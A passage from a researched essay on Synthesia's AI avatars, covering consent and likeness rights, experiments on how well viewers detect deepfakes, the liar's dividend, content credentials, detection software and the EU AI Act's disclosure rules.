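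Öhman also said that data contracts don't apply after a person dies. This is probably too broad legally, since some contractual rights pass to a person's estate. But a dead actor cannot opt out, and a colleague who has died cannot open an account to reclaim an avatar. Synthesia's three-year term limits this problem for actors better than a permanent licence would. Eileen Guo, Heikkilä's colleague at MIT Technology Review, reported in 2023 that Meta had licensed actors' faces and expressions on terms that let it use them indefinitely. Synthesia said it would delete Heikkilä's avatar after the experiment.

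### "Synthetic media" and "deepfake"

Heikkilä wondered whether the distinction between "synthetic media" and "deepfake" was "fundamentally meaningless". Dewhirst's case is a good test of the distinction because its two criteria, consent and purpose, conflict. The newscast was synthetic media because he had consented to the avatar, but it was also a deepfake because its purpose was disinformation. "Synthetic media", the company's preferred term, works well for a training video with a willing presenter, which meets both criteria, but the newscast has no technical feature that distinguishes it from such a video.

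Synthesia's consent procedure protects the person in the video more than it protects the viewer. Copying someone without permission is wrong in itself, even if the avatar only explains how to file expenses, and the procedure makes this much less likely. A viewer who knows that a video came from Synthesia can infer that the person shown agreed to have an avatar, which is some protection against fraud. But the viewer still can't tell whether that person wrote, approved or even saw the words.

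Synthesia's guidance on impersonation only partly addresses this. It prohibits an avatar from claiming to be a specific real person without disclosure, but one of its acceptable scripts for a personal avatar begins "Hi, I'm Judy, the Principal Manager at Bosch." A new employee watching that video could reasonably believe that Judy had recorded the message on camera. Judy's consent does not correct that belief, and the viewer would have to be told, by a label or some other means, that she had not.

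Consent rules also do not protect people cloned with tools that lack them. *Gen AI apps are cloning your likeness without consent* (Voica, 2024) describes the case of Olga Loiek, a Ukrainian student with a YouTube channel about wellness. Someone fed her videos into a Chinese company's cloning platform to create a Russian woman who praised Russia's military and was looking for a Chinese husband. The company did not respond to reporters. Voica works for a competitor and so has a commercial reason to highlight the case, but Loiek told him she would never condone the statements.

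Voica proposed that the law should forbid companies from releasing products that clone people without consent. He also wanted companies to tell people how they will use a likeness, where they will store it and for how long. Synthesia's spoken statement for photo avatars covers only how the likeness will be used, and only in general terms.

Hayleigh Bosher, a legal scholar at Brunel University of London, argues that Britain's existing mix of intellectual property, defamation and criminal law does not adequately address the harms of deepfakes. She proposes a personality right that people could not sign away and that would last for 70 years after death. This would answer half of Öhman's objection, because someone could still object after the person had died, but it would not settle what happens to the data when a company fails.

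In November 2026, Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett were among the actors who signed an open letter from Equity asking for such rights (Euronews, *Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett among actors urging UK government*, 2026). Under the union's plan, performers could license their likeness for agreed uses and periods, and anyone could object to an unauthorised replica. UK law already bans creating or sharing fake intimate images without permission, but performers have "no direct protections" against digital replicas, according to the media lawyer John Enser, quoted in Inquisitr. The government promised to begin consulting by the end of the year. A new British right could help an actor like Dewhirst, who signed with a London company. It would do much less for Loiek, unless a court could enforce it against the company that copied her.

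## Whether viewers can tell an avatar from real footage

Riparbelli's 2024 remark that Synthesia was "98% there" does not seem to rest on any published test, and it is hard to say what such a test would measure. If he meant that 98% of viewers would take an avatar for a real person, he set a standard that real footage doesn't meet. In recent experiments with clips of people talking, viewers who were looking for fakes called 21% to 28% of the genuine clips fake. They would presumably call a flawless avatar fake about as often, so a fair test would compare how often viewers flag avatars with how often they flag real footage.

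Researchers who commented on the avatars for MIT Technology Review were more guarded. Jack Saunders of the University of Bath, discussing the full-body avatars in June 2024, thought they still had flaws, but not ones viewers would look for. Anna Eiserbeck, a psychologist at Humboldt University of Berlin, thought Williams's 2025 avatar might pass at first glance but felt empty. Both knew they were watching an avatar. If they are right, whether viewers can tell depends a good deal on how long they watch and whether they have reason to be suspicious.

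### Experiments with talking heads

A 2024 meta-analysis by Alexander Diel and colleagues, covering 56 papers, found that people's ability to detect deepfakes was close to chance. Many of the deepfakes in those papers are now several generations old, so newer experiments are more informative.

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) used five-second silent clips of one person speaking to a camera, at a podium or in a studio. The fakes came from seven general video generators, including Google's Veo 3.1. An estimated 118 people, mostly students at technical universities, judged sets of 30 clips, half of them fake. They recognised 52.6% of the new fakes and correctly identified 76.0% of the matching real clips as real. The same viewers caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two collections of face swaps, lip-syncing and animated faces.

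The paper's subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", goes too far. Viewers flagged 52.6% of the fake clips and 24.0% of the real ones, whereas guessing would produce equal rates. The subtitle does fit LTX 2.3 when it started from the first frame of a real video. Viewers flagged those clips 25.2% of the time, about as often as real footage, though this result comes from only 107 judgements. It matters for avatars because Synthesia also makes some of them from a photo of a real person. At the other extreme, viewers caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0, so no single detection rate describes all AI video.

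Sound gives viewers more cues. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (Chen and Goh, 2026) tested 195 adults aged 21 to 40 on short clips of public figures speaking. Each person judged two real clips and two deepfakes. They recognised 72% of the deepfakes and 79% of the real clips, and were equally confident about both. The deepfakes came from public sources such as YouTube. Fakes that someone has already identified may be easier to spot than average, so the 72% may overstate how well viewers detect deepfakes in general.

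*Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether feedback helps people tell fake videos from real ones. Its 110 participants judged 40 videos from each of two older collections, learned the right answer after each one, and then judged the same videos again. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0% on one collection and from 59.5% to 68.2% on the other. Some of this gain may come from memory, since the videos were the same. Participants mainly got better at catching fakes, while the share of real videos they called fake did not change significantly. They also overestimated their accuracy by about 12 percentage points.

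| Experiment | Viewers | Fakes | Fakes recognised | Real clips called fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues | About 118 | Recent video generators, silent | 53% | 24% |
| Chen and Goh | 195 | Altered clips of public figures, with sound | 72% | 21% |
| Hashmi and colleagues, first collection | 110 | Older face and voice manipulation | 51% before feedback | 24% before feedback |
| Hashmi and colleagues, second collection | The same 110 | Older fakes in more varied conditions | 47% before feedback | 28% before feedback |

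The older fakes fooled one group of viewers at least as often as the newest ones fooled another, but the samples and clips differ too much for the rows to show much about progress in the technology. *DF26* provides better evidence that recent generators are harder to spot, because the same people judged old and new techniques under the same conditions.

*Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) reports more encouraging results. Its 200 participants were right 74% of the time on a standard collection of deepfakes and 78% on face-swapped home videos. Combining several people's ratings raised accuracy to 89% and 93%, evidently because viewers don't all make the same mistakes. An online audience might benefit in the same way if its members judged independently, but people who read each other's comments seldom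 do.

### Tests that used avatars

None of these experiments included Synthesia's avatars. The nearest test of competing products is a pilot, *Real or Rendered* (Halilović, 2026), which used eight tools to make videos of the same woman saying one sentence. All seven viewers recognised the original recording. Two thought HeyGen's avatar was real, and four thought Akool's was. Seven people are far too few to rank the products, but the pilot shows that viewers can accept an avatar as real even while checking for fakes.

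There seems to be no published figure for how often people mistake a Synthesia avatar for real footage. Researchers have used Synthesia in several experiments, but mostly as a convenient way to produce a presenter. *Is the evaluation of performance gender specific?* describes a 2022 experiment in which students in Bern rated talks by Synthesia avatars. *Learning Gain and User Experience of AI Avatar–Based and Human-Presented Explainer Videos* compares a Synthesia presenter with a human one in a lesson on fuel cells. The closest to a detection study is *Design and methodological process for assessing quasi-experiments in virtual reality environments*, a methods paper on testing deepfake recognition with material made in Synthesia.

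The most useful of these experiments appears in *Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions* (2026), in which Benadof, Cabezas and Schwartz assigned 650 American adults to watch aftercare instructions from a real woman, a realistic Synthesia avatar or a cartoon-like one. Some of the avatar viewers learned beforehand that AI had generated the video. The rest, like most people watching a training video, had no particular reason to look for a fake.

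Viewers rated the unlabelled realistic avatar about as highly as the real woman for clarity, usefulness, engagement and voice, but lower for appearance. They may have noticed something artificial, or just preferred the real woman's looks. In written comments, viewers called the presenter "the woman" or "the lady". They may have been fooled, but people also use such words for characters they know are invented. The researchers did not ask viewers whether the presenter was real. They also ran the experiment in December 2023, before Expressive Avatars came out.

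In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, most viewers who received a warning still failed to identify the single deepfake. The detection rates in the table come from people whose only task was to judge authenticity, so an employee half-watching a safety video would probably catch fewer fakes.

### Strangers and acquaintances

Heikkilä thought her avatar could fool people who did not know her well. PsyPost's *The surprising link between conspiracy mentality and deepfake detection ability* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants detected deepfakes better when they were familiar with the celebrity. But in a later study, *You Can't Spot a Deepfake*, Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026) found that viewers accepted 31.9% of fakes of familiar public figures as real, compared with 26.7% of fakes overall. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar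 faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, found the same difficulty with still images.

Participants in the study by Arisoy and colleagues identified the impostor 95% of the time when shown real footage of a lookalike. People seem to notice quickly when a face belongs to the wrong person, but a personal avatar has the right face, so only its movement, voice and choice of words can give it away.

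Celebrities are also a poor substitute for colleagues or relatives. Most people know a celebrity from edited footage, and the clips in this experiment were silent. Heikkilä's partner noticed her avatar's voice more than its face, and a silent test would have removed that clue. Whether acquaintances can spot an avatar matters most for personal avatars, because the people who watch a manager's avatar usually work with that manager. Testing this would require colleagues to judge avatars of each other, with sound.

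### False alarms and the liar's dividend

In detection experiments, viewers usually see equal numbers of real and fake clips. The proportions are different outside the laboratory, which changes how often viewers are right when they suspect a clip is fake.

Take an invented example. Of 1,000 videos, 50 are synthetic, and viewers judge 60% of each kind correctly. They flag 30 of the 50 synthetic videos. They also wrongly flag 40% of the 950 real ones, which is 380. The share of flagged videos that are synthetic is therefore

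30 / (30 + 380) ≈ 7%.

If 50 of 1,000 videos are synthetic, a video that a viewer flags has only a 7% chance of being synthetic, compared with 5% for any video picked at random. With the detection rates from *DF26*, that chance would still be only about 10%. If half of the videos were synthetic, as in a typical experiment, about 60% of those flagged by the first group of viewers would be synthetic.

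So most of the videos that people doubt would be genuine. When people know fakes exist and so doubt real footage, liars gain an advantage called the liar's dividend. In the example, a politician filmed taking a bribe could dismiss the video as AI-generated, and 40% of viewers would already suspect that it was. The politician doesn't need to make a fake or name a tool that could have made one. More realistic avatars make the excuse more plausible, even if nobody has ever misused them.

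Leibowicz told Heikkilä she worried it would become easier to "plausibly deny and cast doubt on real material", in courts and financial services as well as in the news. Sandra Wachter, of the Oxford Internet Institute, thought people might have to "say goodbye to finding out about the truth in a quick way". A viewer who cannot trust a first impression has to check where the video came from.

Two studies give these worries some support. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), viewers recognised only 64% of real footage as real and tended to assume that videos were synthetic. The footage was historical, cinematic or natural scenery, so the rate may not apply to talking heads. *Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), a study of 100 people, reports that watching realistic AI videos disrupts confidence in the authentic ones that follow. Viewers with less confidence in real videos may still not believe a politician's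 denial, and neither study tested whether they would.

The invented example also leaves out context that viewers can check, such as who posted a video, whether other outlets carried it and whether the speaker would say such a thing. Chen and Goh found that viewers tended to do better on real clips when they combined several kinds of clue, though no two strategies differed significantly from each other. Someone who checks the source would raise far fewer false alarms than the viewers in the example.

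### Is realism harmless in corporate video?

If staff or customers know that an avatar is speaking, nobody is deceived, and realism may make the message easier to take in. The dental experiment partly supports this. Viewers were as willing to follow instructions from the realistic avatar as from the real woman (6.53 and 6.52 on a seven-point scale), but slightly less willing to follow them from the cartoon-like avatar (6.27). Understanding was about the same for all three.

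The evidence that video teaches better than text is weaker. Fortune (2025) based the business case on the claim that most people, especially younger workers, absorb information more readily from video. In *Adult learners recall and recognition performance and affective feedback* (2024), people learned equally well from a human instructor, an avatar and plain text. They mostly preferred the videos, and felt no differently about the avatar than about the human. A company might reasonably pay for that preference, since staff may not finish a document they dislike.

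The main argument against realism concerns what happens outside the intended use. A clip can leave the company without its label or the email that explained it. Staff who regularly see their chief executive's avatar may also get used to acting on its messages, which a fraudster could exploit. Arisoy and colleagues recount a 2019 fraud in which criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate the head of a German parent company and got the manager of its British subsidiary to send them $243,000. A familiar face would have made the call even more convincing. Companies can reduce this risk by requiring a second form of confirmation for payments, whether or not they use avatars.

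A clearly labelled training video seems unlikely to do much harm. Realism is more of a problem when it matters whether the person shown actually said the words, as with an apology, a promise or an instruction to move money.

### Labels, content credentials and the law

A visible label is the simplest remedy, and it works even if the avatar is flawless, but only if viewers see it and let it affect what they believe. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* tested whether warnings change belief, using a video that made a woman appear guilty. Of the viewers who saw the deepfake without a warning, 87.5% believed she was guilty, compared with 56% of those specifically told that the video was fake. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports a similar pattern with a fake witness, where a warning affected whether viewers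 thought the video was fake more than how reliable they found it.

Companies may also worry that a label will put viewers off. In the dental experiment, people who knew the realistic presenter was an avatar found the video less engaging and were less willing to return to the dentist than those who saw the real woman. The difference in willingness was about 0.3 points out of seven. But willingness was also about 0.15 points lower among people who saw the unlabelled avatar, a gap small enough to be chance, so the label may account for only half of the difference.

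Content credentials are records of a file's origin that software can check. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. A camera or an AI tool attaches a record of how it made the file and a cryptographic signature. Anyone can then check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. The signature does not prove that what a speaker says is true. Screen recording a video, or uploading it to a site that strips such data, removes the record, so missing credentials do not show whether a file is real or AI-generated.

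Credentials probably help more in defending genuine footage than in catching fakes. A forger has no reason to attach an honest record, but a news organisation can sign its recordings, which makes it harder for others to falsely claim they are fake. In a January article from the University at Buffalo (2026), the deepfake researcher Siwei Lyu expected the main defence to shift from human judgement to signed media and forensic software.

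Detection software is not yet dependable. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors on their new clips. When given a random fake clip and a random real one, the best detector rated the fake as more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Retraining that detector on clips from one recent generator raised its score to at least 93% on three of the four commercial generators, but left it at about 70% on the fourth, Kling 3.0. Detectors can improve quickly, but they need repeated retraining, and the choice of training clips matters.

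The EU AI Act goes further than Synthesia's rule against undisclosed impersonation. Under Article 50, organisations that use AI to make a deepfake must clearly disclose that the content is artificial, no later than when a viewer first sees it. For obviously artistic, satirical or fictional works, they can do this in a way that does not spoil the work. Companies that supply the AI tools must mark the output in a machine-readable form. They must also make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless that is obvious, a duty relevant to Synthesia's interactive avatars.

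The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for all these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers of tools already on the market more time to add machine-readable marks, but it did not propose changing the date for disclosing deepfakes.

The Act's definition of a deepfake covers AI-generated video that resembles existing people and would falsely appear authentic. The definition does not depend on consent or a harmful purpose, so calling a video "synthetic media" makes no difference. The avatar of Judy, the manager in Synthesia's sample script, would probably count, so her employer would have to disclose it. The case of an invented face is less clear because it may not resemble any existing person, although viewers could be just as wrong about whether anyone was filmed.
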